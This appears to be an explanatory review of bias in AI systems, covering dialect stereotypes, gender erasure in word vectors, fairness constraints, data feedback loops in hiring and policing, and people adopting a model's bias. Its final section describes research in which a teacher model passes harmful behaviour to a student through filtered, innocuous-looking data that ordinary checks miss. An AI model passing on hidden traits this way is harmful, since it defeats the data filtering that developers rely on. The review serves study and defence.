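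Hofmann and colleagues found that the models' stereotypes about speakers of African American English were more negative than any recorded human stereotypes about African Americans. However, the models judged speakers from their dialect, while the people surveyed described African Americans as a named group, and some may have hidden their views. Other experiments have found that people also judge speakers of African American English to be less educated and more criminal, but these experiments used different measures, so they can't show whether people or models are more prejudiced. Bai and colleagues describe GPT-4's answers on race as more extreme than people's, but they also advise against comparing their scores with people's scores on the original association test.

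Oldenhof and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison by giving 83 Dutch speakers and a range of models the same rating task about *Straattaal*, a street variety of Dutch that borrows words from languages such as Sranan and Moroccan Arabic. People and models linked it to speakers with a migration background to a similar degree. Some of that link is knowledge of where the variety came from. In a separate word test, larger and newer models made the association more strongly than smaller and older ones. The people took a reaction-time test instead, so we can't tell from the scores whether the models made the association more strongly than people did.

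A few comparisons do show a larger bias in models than in people. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) found that language models and people judging the same descriptions of products and papers made different choices, with the models more often choosing those written by a language model. However, this bias concerns who wrote the text, not race, gender or age.

There is also evidence of bias reduction. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-5.4 mini favoured Black names by 0.1 points, a much smaller gap than among human employers, who favoured white names by about 2 points. Llama 3.1 8B, however, favoured Black names by 3 points. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) asked 77 models to complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models favoured their own side and disparaged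 outsiders, but only some of the post-trained models did.

The commentary also claims that many biases are getting worse with each generation of models. The dialect and word-association studies support this claim for hidden stereotypes in larger models, although reasoning sharply reduced the word-association scores of GPT and Claude. But for names on job applications, the gap in OpenAI's models shrank from 2.1 points in favour of white applicants in 2023 to almost none in 2026.

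## Why deliberate attempts to remove inherited bias often succeed only in part

OpenAI's models now treat job applications with Black and white names almost equally, yet newer models still penalise African American English. When developers deliberately correct bias, they often remove one measurable sign of it but leave much of what produced that sign in the model or the data.

### Taking gender out of word vectors

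Before today's language models, many programs represented each word as a fixed list of numbers, called a word vector. Words that people use in similar contexts get similar vectors. The differences between vectors also carry meaning, so the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) found that in vectors built from Google News, a similar step leads from "computer programmer" to "homemaker". They generated 150 analogies for "he" and "she" and had ten people rate each one. For 29 of the analogies, at least five of the ten raters saw a stereotype.

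To correct the vectors, they took ten pairs such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", subtracted one vector in each pair from the other, and found the single direction g that best summarised the ten differences. For every word that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", they then calculated

new vector = w − (w·g)·g

where w is the old vector and w·g measures how far it points along the gender direction. They rescaled the result to its original length. Finally, they adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that both were equally close to every neutral word.

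The correction that Bolukbasi and colleagues applied to word vectors guarantees that "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he". They knew that gender also affects how neutral words relate to each other. In the original vectors, "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67% of its similarity to "softball" to gender. After the correction, "receptionist" was no longer among the five occupations most associated with softball, but "bookkeeper" still was.

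In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested how much gender information remained in these vectors and in a second set, whose designers had tried to confine gender to a single number during training. They used a program to sort the 1,000 most gendered words into two groups without gender labels. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words labelled as male or female and tested it on 4,000 others. Guessing would be right half the time in both tests.

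| Test | Vectors corrected afterwards | Vectors with gender confined in training |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting, ordinary vectors | 99.9% | 100% |
| Sorting, corrected vectors | 92.5% | 85.6% |
| Classifier, ordinary vectors | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| Classifier, corrected vectors | 88.9% | 96.5% |

Most of the information about gender survived because words that had been close together stayed close together. Suppose each vector has three numbers, and the first represents gender. Let "nurse" be (0.6, 0.8, 0), "receptionist" (0.6, 0.7, 0.4) and "engineer" (−0.6, 0.1, 0.8). Setting the first number to zero leaves the distance between "nurse" and "receptionist" at 0.41 and reduces the distance between "nurse" and "engineer" from 1.60 to 1.06. "Nurse" is still more than twice as far from "engineer" as from "receptionist", so a classifier that learns that "nurse" was a female word before the change will predict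 that "receptionist" was too.

Some of the information the classifier recovered does not reflect prejudice. Words about football, for example, belong together because they share a topic, regardless of who plays the sport. The tests also used only the most gendered words in the vocabulary. But a résumé classifier trained on biased decisions could use all of this information, just as it can use proxy features after an engineer deletes the protected attribute.

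### What linear erasure guarantees

Later methods remove more than one hand-picked direction. *LEACE* (2023) describes a way to edit the vectors that a model computes for whole texts or images. The method changes the vectors as little as possible while making their average the same for women and men. The paper proves that when the averages match, a linear model trained to predict gender can do no better than giving everyone the same score. It also proves the reverse, so an edit that leaves the averages different would not achieve this.

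Nonlinear models may still recover gender. Suppose half the women have a value of −1 on some feature, half have +1, and every man has 0. Both groups average zero, so a linear model learns nothing about gender from the feature, but a model that squares the value identifies everyone's gender. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to four image models' vectors for photographs of celebrities, then tried to recover facial attributes, such as whether a person was smiling. On new photographs, linear models reached an average AUC of 0.54 to 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, while small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90.

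Erasure can still reduce bias in decisions if the model that makes them is linear. The *LEACE* paper tested a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies, and measured the gap between how often it correctly classified women and men in each profession. Erasing gender reduced the typical gap from 19.8 percentage points to 8.4, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

A gap remains partly because LEACE equalises the averages of all women and all men, while the test compares women and men in the same profession. Suppose a dataset contains only nurses and surgeons, and 80% of the women but 20% of the men are nurses. If a linear model gives nurses a score of 1 and surgeons a score of 0, whatever their gender, the women average 0.8 and the men 0.2. Erasure makes these averages equal, so if nurses still score 1 point above surgeons of the same gender, women must now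 score 0.6 points lower than men in the same profession, where before they scored the same.

He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable when a protected attribute is correlated with the thing to predict. Any linear score that remains useful after overall erasure will then differ between groups among people with the same true answer. They found a strong example in chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, where about 88% of the images with a chest tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. Erasing information about the tubes reduced a linear model's AUC for detecting collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731, and patients who had received a tube became harder to diagnose than patients who hadn't. Yet an attacker who knew the diagnosis could still detect the tubes with an AUC of 0.771, down from 0.870.

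They also tried erasing information about the tubes separately among patients with and without a collapsed lung. This brought the diagnostic AUC back up to 0.865 and left the tubes about as detectable as before, at 0.767. However, the average vectors of patients with and without tubes now differ, because the two groups have different rates of collapsed lung. Developers therefore have to choose between equal averages overall and equal treatment of people with the same condition.

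### Fairness constraints as a cure for biased labels

Engineers can also leave the inputs unchanged and restrict which models training can produce. A common restriction, equal opportunity, allows only models that accept the same share of the people labelled 1 in each group. Such restrictions usually make a model fit its training data less well, but Blum and Stangl (2019) prove in *Recovering from Biased Data* that when those data are biased, a restriction can make the model more accurate on unbiased data.

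Suppose 800 people from group A and 200 from group B apply for jobs, and half of each group has a certificate. In both groups, 90% of certificate holders and 10% of the others are qualified, so the best rule is to accept the certificate holders. The labels for A are correct, but recruiters labelled 60% of B's qualified applicants as unqualified. Of B's 100 certificate holders, 90 are qualified but only 36 are labelled qualified. A model that uses group membership as an input and minimises errors on these labels will therefore reject everyone in B.

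| Rule | Errors against the labels | True errors | Accepted, of those labelled 1 in A | Accepted, of those labelled 1 in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept holders from A only | 120 | 180 | 90% | 0% |
| Accept holders from both groups | 148 | 100 | 90% | 90% |
| Reject everyone | 440 | 500 | 0% | 0% |

Equal opportunity excludes the rule in the first row. Of the remaining rules, accepting holders from both groups makes the fewest errors against the labels, so training selects it. An engineer who compared the two models on held-out labels would still prefer the biased one, because it makes 120 errors and the other makes 148.

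The method works here because the recruiters overlooked qualified people in B equally often whether or not they had a certificate, so certificate holders still received 90% of B's positive labels. If the recruiters had overlooked 60% of the qualified holders but none of the other qualified applicants, B would have 36 positive labels among holders and 10 among the rest. The best rule, accepting holders, would then accept 90% of the people with positive labels in A but only 78% in B, which would violate equal opportunity.

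Reweighting is a simpler correction. The engineer counts each positive label from B four times, which raises the ratio of positive to negative labels in B to the ratio in A. Among B's holders, the positive labels now total 144 and the negative ones 64, so the model accepts the holders. Among B's non-holders, the totals are 16 and 96, so the model rejects the non-holders.

But reweighting can fail if the data also leave some people out. In an example from Blum and Stangl, a quarter of each group, A and B, is qualified. Recruiters label half of B's qualified members unqualified, and two thirds of B's unqualified members never enter the records. If B has 120 members, the data contain 15 positive labels and 45 negative ones. A quarter of B's labels are positive, as in A, so reweighting changes nothing. But half of B's qualified members still have the wrong label, and with slightly more mislabelling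 the model would reject everyone in B.

Some constraints rule out the best rule. Equalised odds is a stricter version of equal opportunity that also requires the model to accept the same share of people labelled 0 in each group. It would rule out the best rule in the table's example, which accepts 10% of those people in A and 40% in B because many of B's negative labels are wrong. Requiring equal acceptance rates rules out the best rule if qualified members of B are missing from the data, since that rule then accepts a smaller share of the recorded members of B than of A.

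Blum and Stangl assume that the groups are equally qualified, that the best rule is wrong equally often in both, that neither its errors nor the bias depends on people's other features, and that data is unlimited. Under these assumptions, equal opportunity recovers the best rule even if nearly all of B's qualified members are recorded as unqualified, provided that B makes up at most a quarter of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a third of the time. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other kinds of data and models, provided that the most accurate model is fair and meets a formal robustness condition.

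The assumptions behind a fairness constraint add information that biased labels can't provide. If an employer wrongly assumes that two groups are equally qualified, the model will satisfy the constraint but may be less accurate.

### When the correction uses only selected people

A fairness constraint can also fail because the training data leave out some of the people the model will be used on. A bank that has repayment records only for people it lent to can equalise acceptance rates only among the creditworthy people in those records. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, prove that under certain conditions a model corrected on such data will still disadvantage the group that the earlier decisions disadvantaged.

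Suppose the credit scores of creditworthy applicants are spread evenly between 50 and 100 in both group A and group B. In the past, the bank lent to all of these applicants in A but only to those in B who scored above 75. It now sets a separate cut-off for each group so that the model accepts 80% of that group's creditworthy past borrowers. The cut-off is 60 for A and 80 for B. Among all creditworthy applicants, the model therefore accepts 80% of A but only 40% of B. The bank's own data show equal acceptance rates because they include only past borrowers, but the model still holds B to a higher standard, as the bank did before.

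This differs from bias reversal, which happens only when past decision-makers used information that isn't in the records. In the bank example, past decisions depended only on the recorded score, which is accurate for everyone, so all the unfairness comes from the correction.

Kallus and Zhou tested this on New York's stop-and-frisk records. They trained a model to predict whether someone stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon was innocent. Among the people stopped, they chose cut-offs so that the model would wrongly target 11% of innocent people in every racial group. They then estimated what would happen if police applied the same cut-offs to the city's whole population.

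| Group | Innocent people wrongly targeted, among those stopped | Innocent people wrongly targeted, in the whole city |
|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% |
| Black | 11% | 14% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% |
| Other | 11% | 16% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% |

The city-wide figures are rough. The researchers calculated them by giving more weight to stops from precincts and racial groups that were under-represented in the records. They assumed that the people police stopped in each precinct and racial group resembled the rest of that group, which is unlikely, since officers usually stop people because of something they notice.

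The same weighting can be a remedy. A bank that keeps every application, including those it rejected, can estimate how likely each kind of applicant was to get a loan. It can then give more weight to borrowers who resemble rejected applicants and reset its cut-offs. This works only if the bank lent to at least some people of each kind and its decisions depended on facts in the files.

### Whether a correction survives fine-tuning

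Many developers fine-tune a pretrained model on a smaller dataset for their own task. Correcting the pretrained model once could benefit everyone who builds on it, but fine-tuning may undo the correction. The biography experiment shows how this can happen on a small scale. When the researchers refitted the profession classifier to vectors without linear gender information, its accuracy rose from 77.3% to 78.1%, but the typical gap between women and men rose from 8.4 points to 15.8. Most of the original improvement disappeared, probably because the refitted classifier relied on other features that correlated with both gender and profession.

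In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) found that reducing bias in a pretrained language model did little to reduce discrimination after fine-tuning on two classification tasks. Bias in the fine-tuning data better explained the differences between groups. However, simply changing how often groups and labels appeared together in that data didn't help when the model was pretrained.

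Wang and Russakovsky were more hopeful about image models in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023). They found that fine-tuned models inherited bias from pretrained ones, but that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data could correct it, often with almost no loss of accuracy. This held both when a group was under-represented and when it was misleadingly correlated with the label.

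Both studies suggest that developers should pay close attention to the fine-tuning data, regardless of any changes to the pretrained model. Their results differ on how easily a change in those data overrides what the model learned earlier. The difference could come from the type of model, the task or the particular changes to the data. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) are pessimistic about later corrections in general, citing evidence from Ghate and colleagues (2025) that bias from pretraining persists through fine-tuning.

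### Editing features inside a finished model

Some recent methods change a model's internal calculations while it is running instead of retraining it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with Stable Diffusion in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Because a single number inside an image generator often responds to several unrelated things, such as hair length and lighting, they trained a second network to convert these numbers into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They measured how much each feature affected a classifier's judgement of the pictured person's gender, age or race, then strengthened or weakened the most influential features.

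The table shows how far the images were from an even split between categories, averaged across four occupations. A score of zero means an even split, and a 90:10 split between men and women scores 0.57. For comparison, Shi and colleagues also tested fine-tuning and a method that shifts the model's internal numbers in a learned direction.

| Method | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
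| Editing selected features | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 |
| Pushing in a learned direction | 0.305 | 0.052 | 0.175 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.050 | 0.746 | 0.198 |

No method worked well for all three attributes: gender, age and race. Editing selected features nearly balanced gender and age but removed only 28% of the imbalance in race. Shi and colleagues list the difficulty of identifying some racial features as one of their method's limits. Fine-tuning balanced gender and greatly reduced the imbalance in race, but left age almost unchanged. Results also depended on the image generator. In another model, which draws faces without a prompt, editing features balanced gender almost perfectly but reduced the imbalance in age only from 0.592 to 0.401.

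The features that affected gender included short hair and moustaches, so editing them can produce equal numbers of men and women who still look stereotypical. A feature for turning the head to the side affected both gender and age, so correcting one attribute may shift another.

Karvonen and Marks had more consistent success with language models that make hiring decisions. They found the internal directions that corresponded to race and gender and neutralised them while the models assessed candidates. Gaps in interview rates, which had reached 12 points, fell below 2.5 points in every test. The edit is applied during each decision, and no later training can undo it because the model isn't retrained. The result also suggests that a linear edit can remove most of the information about race and gender that these decisions relied on.

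### Adding words to users' prompts

The simplest correction is to change the prompt without changing the model. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, released in 2022, produced mostly images of white men for prompts such as "CEO". According to Biderman and colleagues, OpenAI responded by secretly adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts.

Suppose a model draws women for 5% of "CEO" prompts, but always draws a woman when the prompt includes "female". If the developer adds "female" to 45% of the prompts, women's share of the images rises to 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.05, or about 48%. But the model's weights haven't changed, so anyone who runs it without the additions will still get women only 5% of the time. The additions also don't help with prompts that the developer's rules miss, or with stereotypes in clothing, poses and backgrounds.

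Biderman and colleagues compare this with Google Photos, which labelled Black users as apes. After failing to fix the underlying error, Google stopped the software from recognising primates at all. This prevents the offensive label, but the software still can't identify gorillas more than a decade later.

### Intervening during pretraining

Biderman and colleagues argue that researchers should watch bias develop during training and act before it becomes established. If checkpoints show a stereotype growing, for example, developers could change the mix of data for the rest of the run. The paper proposes this research but does not test a particular method. Since stereotypes can form early in pretraining, as they did in OLMo 2 1B, developers would have to act quickly.

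They would also need to know which change to make. Biderman and colleagues consider how to train an image generator so that the share of women in its pictures of each profession matches the share of women who work in it. Matching the training images to the workforce isn't enough, and they know of no training method that achieves the goal. One reason is that the captions Stable Diffusion is trained on differ from the prompts people give it. The guidance setting and the number of generation steps, which can be changed after training, can also alter the share of women, so data that produce the right share at one setting may produce the wrong one at another.

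The random seed alone can move a model's stereotype score by a few points, which makes it harder to judge whether an intervention has worked. If a developer changes the data halfway through a single training run and the score falls by 2 points, the fall might be due to chance. Finding out would require several runs with the change and several without it, which few organisations can afford for a large model.

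## What happens when a model's outputs become new training data

When developers replace a model, the new model's training data may include the old one's outputs, along with any bias the old model added. A bias too small to matter in one model can grow over several generations of models.

In this feedback loop, a model produces outputs, such as applicant scores, photo tags or text. Someone records these outputs, or their effects, such as who got hired. Developers then train the next model on these records, usually mixed with older data and new human decisions.

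### How a small amplification compounds

Suppose a firm's recruiters hire 30% of applicants from group A and 20% from group B, and the gap in each model's decisions is 2 percentage points wider than the gap in its training data. The first model learns from the recruiters' decisions, so its gap is 12 points. If that model makes all the hiring decisions and the second model learns only from those, the second model's gap is 14 points. If each later model learns only from the previous model's decisions, the tenth model's gap is 30 points.

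The result is different if recruiters still decide half the applications, with the same 10-point gap as before. The second model's data then have a gap of 11 points, halfway between 10 and 12, so its own gap is 13. Let a be the number of points by which a model's gap exceeds the recruiters' gap, and let h be the share of new decisions that recruiters make. For the next model,

next a = 2 + (1 − h)·a

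which stops growing when a reaches 2/h.

| Share decided by recruiters | 1st model's gap | 2nd | 5th | 10th | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 14 | 20 | 30 | Keeps growing |
| 20% | 12 | 13.6 | 16.7 | 18.9 | 20 |
| 50% | 12 | 13 | 13.9 | 14.0 | 14 |

In this example, each model learns only from the newest decisions. If the firm also trains on its older records, the gap grows more slowly but eventually reaches the same size, as long as recruiters keep making some of the decisions.

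Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, prove a general version of this result. If each round adds m examples from people and k from the current model, the total amplification never exceeds

δ × (m + k)/m

where δ is the most by which training can make a model's bias differ from that of its data. The proof requires four conditions:

- The limit δ must hold whatever labels the data contain, including labels that earlier models have already skewed.
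- People must keep adding examples that are like the original ones.
- δ must not increase as the dataset grows.
- The inputs must stay the same. A model may affect how people tag their photographs, for example, but not which photographs they take.

The size of δ depends heavily on how a model turns probabilities into answers. Suppose a set of photographs shows women in hospital uniforms, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to distinguish them. A model that always gives the most likely answer tags them all as nurses, so the new data for the next model contains hardly any women tagged as doctors. A model that picks answers at random in proportion to their probabilities tags about two thirds as nurses, so the proportions stay roughly the same.

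Taori and Hashimoto tested the theory on a set of images, half of which showed dogs. After 90 rounds, the share of images that the model labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.3 percentage points when the model supplied half of the new labels, and by 0.8 points when it supplied 80%. Although the classifier always gave its most likely answer, classifiers that fit their training data almost perfectly often reproduce its proportions. The models also became more accurate because the dataset grew tenfold, so a developer might accept the small increase in bias.

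The results were much worse for the photographs of activities that Zhao and colleagues had used. For activities in which women made up about 70% of the people, the first model labelled 90% as women. After 16 rounds, the figure was 95% when the model supplied half of the new labels and 97% when it supplied 80%. For activities with a male majority, the predictions shifted towards men. With a δ of 20 points, the formula allows at least 40 points of amplification, which would take women's share past 100%, so it sets no effective limit here. The first model, before any feedback, accounts for 20 points of the total increase of 25 to 27.

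In a third experiment, GPT-2, an early language model, completed sentences for 13 rounds and supplied 80% of the new text. The researchers counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive writing. When the model chose words at random from the likelier options, the average number per text rose from 0.4 to 0.6. When it searched for the likeliest continuation, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, more than the formula predicted from the first model's error. Training the model five times as long, until it had nearly memorised its data, reduced the final average to 0.8. But the extra training also made the model far worse at predicting new text, so it is hardly a practical remedy.

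### Mixing generated images into the data

The theory gives an upper limit, and actual changes can be smaller or in the opposite direction. In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) replaced 20% to 100% of the images in two captioned collections with pictures that Stable Diffusion generated from the same captions. They then trained one kind of model to match images with text and two others to write captions.

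Bias grew on some measures but not on others. When the matching model had to find the image for a caption, the gap in success between age groups widened as the share of generated images rose, the gap between women and men narrowed, and the gap between people with lighter and darker skin stayed about the same. Half of the tests on this model showed no clear trend. For the caption writers, the researchers measured how much more the models' captions revealed about a person's skin tone than human captions did. One model's score rose from 1.1 to 3.1, while the other's was 2.2 both when the training data contained no generated images and when it contained only generated images.

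Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the original collections were already very skewed, so generated images with a similar skew would change little. One set they checked had about ten times as many images of lighter-skinned people as of darker-skinned people. Second, Stable Diffusion often blurred faces, especially in groups, which may have kept the new models from learning about gender or age. They warn against relying on that flaw, since later generators may not have it.

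The design may also have understated the problem. Seshadri and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion exaggerated gender imbalances much less when its prompts were real captions than when they were short requests like "a photo of an engineer". The generated images that people post online may come from prompts more like the short requests. And the experiment covers only one round of replacement, so it can't show whether small changes would add up over several rounds.

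### Police patrols and the records they create

In predictive policing, a model's outputs affect new training data indirectly. A program uses past crime records to suggest where police should patrol, officers find crimes where they patrol, and those crimes enter the records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a simple model to explain why this can go wrong even if the police treat everyone alike.

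A simple model of policing has one officer, two areas, and an urn with a red ball for every recorded crime in area A and a black ball for every one in area B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the area it represents. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The aim is for each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

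If the two areas have the same crime rate, the officer should divide the days equally, but nothing pushes the urn towards an even split. Starting with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely. If the rates differ, the result is worse. Let x be A's share of the balls, and suppose a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. A's expected share of new balls is

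10x / (10x + 11(1 − x))

If x starts at 50%, A's share of new balls is 47.6%, which is its true share of crime. Once x has fallen to 47.6%, A's share of new balls is 45.2%, because the officer visits A less often. The decline continues until all patrols go to B.

Ensign and colleagues also simulated two areas of Oakland, using data from earlier work by Lum and Isaac. Estimated drug use would justify sending 56.7% of patrols to the area with more recorded crime, but the simulated police ended up sending every patrol there.

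Residents also report crimes, and their reports don't depend on where the officer goes. If reports and patrol discoveries count equally, the researchers' formula assigns area A 46.4% of patrols in the 10% and 11% example, close to the correct 47.6%. Reports remove most of the error, but only because the formula assumes that residents of both areas report crime at the true rate. In a simulation of PredPol, a commercial program, patrols remained prone to runaway feedback even with many reports.

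The correction is to discard some of the crimes that patrols discover, in proportion to how often police visit the area. If police go to A 90% of the time, the program drops 90% of the crimes they find there and 10% of those they find in B. The expected number of records that remain is then

A: 0.9 × (A's crime rate) × 0.1

B: 0.1 × (B's crime rate) × 0.9

so the ratio between them is the ratio of the crime rates. Reported crimes stay in the data. With this change to its inputs, the simulated PredPol sent patrols in roughly the right proportions, though the results still varied a lot between runs.

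The correction stops the feedback loop but doesn't fix biased labels, so the program will still learn any difference in how readily officers record offences. Ensign and colleagues say the correction might not work when discovered or reported crime no longer reflects the true crime rate.

### People who pick up a model's bias

Taori and Hashimoto's proof assumes that human data do not change, but people who work with a model may start to judge as it does. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked 50 people to look briefly at groups of 12 faces and say whether each group was, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time.

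The classifier amplified the bias because the answers it learned from were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on correct labels with a 3-point tilt towards "sad", its answers tilted by 3 points too. When they trained it on random labels with the same tilt, it called every group of faces sad. Nothing in the faces predicted the random labels, so its best guess was always the slightly more common label, as it was for the model that tagged every woman as a nurse.

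Another 50 people then did the task while seeing the biased classifier's answers. They gave their own answer first each time, so they couldn't copy. At the start they chose "more sad" about half the time, and by the last block of trials they chose it 61% of the time. People who saw other people's answers showed no such drift. The label "AI" accounted for part of the difference. When the researchers presented the classifier's answers as another person's, the figure reached only 55%.

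Something similar happened with social judgements. Stable Diffusion drew white men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. People were shown six faces of different races and genders and asked to choose the most likely financial manager. They picked the white man 32% of the time before seeing Stable Diffusion's pictures and 38% of the time afterwards, while a comparison group that saw abstract patterns showed no increase. Glickman and Sharot don't know how long such effects last, and they observed only one pass through the loop because they didn't train a second model on the altered judgements. They also found that an accurate algorithm made people more accurate at judging the movement of dots, so the same process can spread good judgement.

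In hiring, people may follow a biased recommendation even if they have no bias of their own. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened résumés for 16 occupations. In each scenario, participants read five résumés and chose three candidates to interview. The candidates were men with similar work histories. Their names and memberships suggested that they were white or, depending on the version, Black, Asian or Hispanic.

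Without AI recommendations, or with balanced ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When simulated AI recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. This happened whether the recommendations matched common stereotypes or contradicted them. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant sometimes followed them. Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status beforehand made participants 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against the stereotype.

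Participants had four minutes per scenario and no real vacancy to fill, so professional recruiters might resist a model's influence more. But the screeners in Cowgill's field experiment also agreed with a model much more often when they knew what it had chosen. Firms that keep a person in charge of every decision may therefore be recording a model's preferences as the recruiter's own.

The hiring example shows how much this can matter. Suppose recruiters still decide half the applications but adopt a share c of the model's excess gap. The equation becomes

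next a = 2 + (1 − h)·a + h·c·a

and a now settles at 2/(h(1 − c)). If c is one half, the excess is 8 points instead of 4, so the final gap is 18 points instead of 14. If recruiters adopt the whole excess, the gap never stops growing, however many decisions they make.

### Biases that a model forms from its own results

All these loops start with a skew in human data or an error in training. A model can also develop a bias about groups that appear in no data. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Princeton and the University of Chicago had language models act as hiring consultants in an imaginary city whose residents came from four invented villages, Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. For each of 40 vacancies, the model chose an applicant from one of the villages and then learned whether that person was a good fit. Applicants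 from all four villages were equally likely to succeed at every job.

The models nevertheless sorted the groups into different kinds of work, and did so more strongly than human participants in the same task. Newer and larger models did it more than older ones. The models drew conclusions from earlier results in the conversation, without being retrained during the game, and tried too few alternatives to find out that everyone was equally good.

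To see how this happens, suppose a model keeps hiring from the same village for a type of job until someone fails. If 90% of hires succeed, the chance that its first five hires all come from one village is 0.9⁴, or 66%. It then has about five results for that village and none for the others. If only 10% succeed, the chance is 0.01%, because early failures make the model try other villages. The models in the experiments likewise separated the groups less when success was rare. But when success rates varied realistically between jobs, even GPT-4o, the fairest model when success was rare, separated the groups again.

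More information about each person helped, and it helped more when it seemed relevant. In a version about placing refugees in Canadian cities, adding age and education reduced the average score for separation between groups by 0.70, while adding hair colour and tattoo shape reduced it by 0.42. Asking the models to be fair had limited effect. The most effective remedy was a bonus for variety, worth 1 point for the first hire from a village in a type of job, half a point for the second, a third of a point for the third, and so on. With this bonus, almost every model spread jobs more evenly than random choice would have, although Gemini remained biased. The bonus rewards the model for trying people it knows little about, as did the bonus for uncertainty in the hiring model that Li and colleagues tested. Wu and colleagues note that the variety bonus can lower overall success if the groups really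 differ, for instance in education.

Other studies separate new bias from inherited bias by removing every cue that models might recognize from their training text. *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (2025) simulated workplaces in which language models assigned tasks to one another and were identified only by number. Stereotypes about particular workers formed within individual runs but didn't follow a consistent pattern across runs, as they would have if they had come from the training text. When the workers had names and descriptions instead, familiar social stereotypes appeared.

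*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) put eight agents, each run by a language model, into two arbitrarily named groups and had them share out points. When giving points away meant a loss for the giver, the group names alone produced favouritism of about 2 points out of 10. A history of earlier rounds added roughly 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 models tested. The study cites an audit that found most reported group effects among language models disappear or reverse under proper controls, so the results from simulated societies need more caution than those from Wu and colleagues' simpler game.

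### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Developers increasingly train language models on text that other models have written. They can filter out text that contains stereotypes, but a model may pass on its preferences through text that seems unrelated to them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, told a "teacher" model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

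Harmful behaviour also passed from teacher to student. A teacher model that gave harmful answers wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and the researchers removed every wrong or suspicious solution. After a student model trained on the rest, about 8% of its replies to ordinary questions were harmful, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers.

The effect depends on the teacher and student starting from the same base model, or from base models that behave very similarly. Training the teacher to like owls moves its weights in a certain direction. Cloud and colleagues prove that if a student with the same starting weights takes a small enough step towards imitating any of the teacher's outputs, its weights never move against that direction and almost always move partly along it. That guarantee doesn't hold for a student with different starting weights, and in the experiments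 such a student usually didn't pick up the preference.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that it doesn't occur reliably for all biases, models and training choices, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small set of added weights. But *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found it in models that also process images, where more data from the teacher could pass on more of the preference. According to work discussed in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026), biases can also pass between different families of models through the meaning of the text.

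Cloud and colleagues' experiments involved animals, trees and harmful answers, not stereotypes about social groups. If stereotypes pass on in the same way, a developer who repeatedly fine-tunes the same base model on its own outputs would face the greatest risk. Training a new base model from different starting weights should block this route. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), ordinary checks of the text would miss the signal. Cloud and colleagues therefore suggest that evaluators also trace which models produced the training data and what those models were built from.
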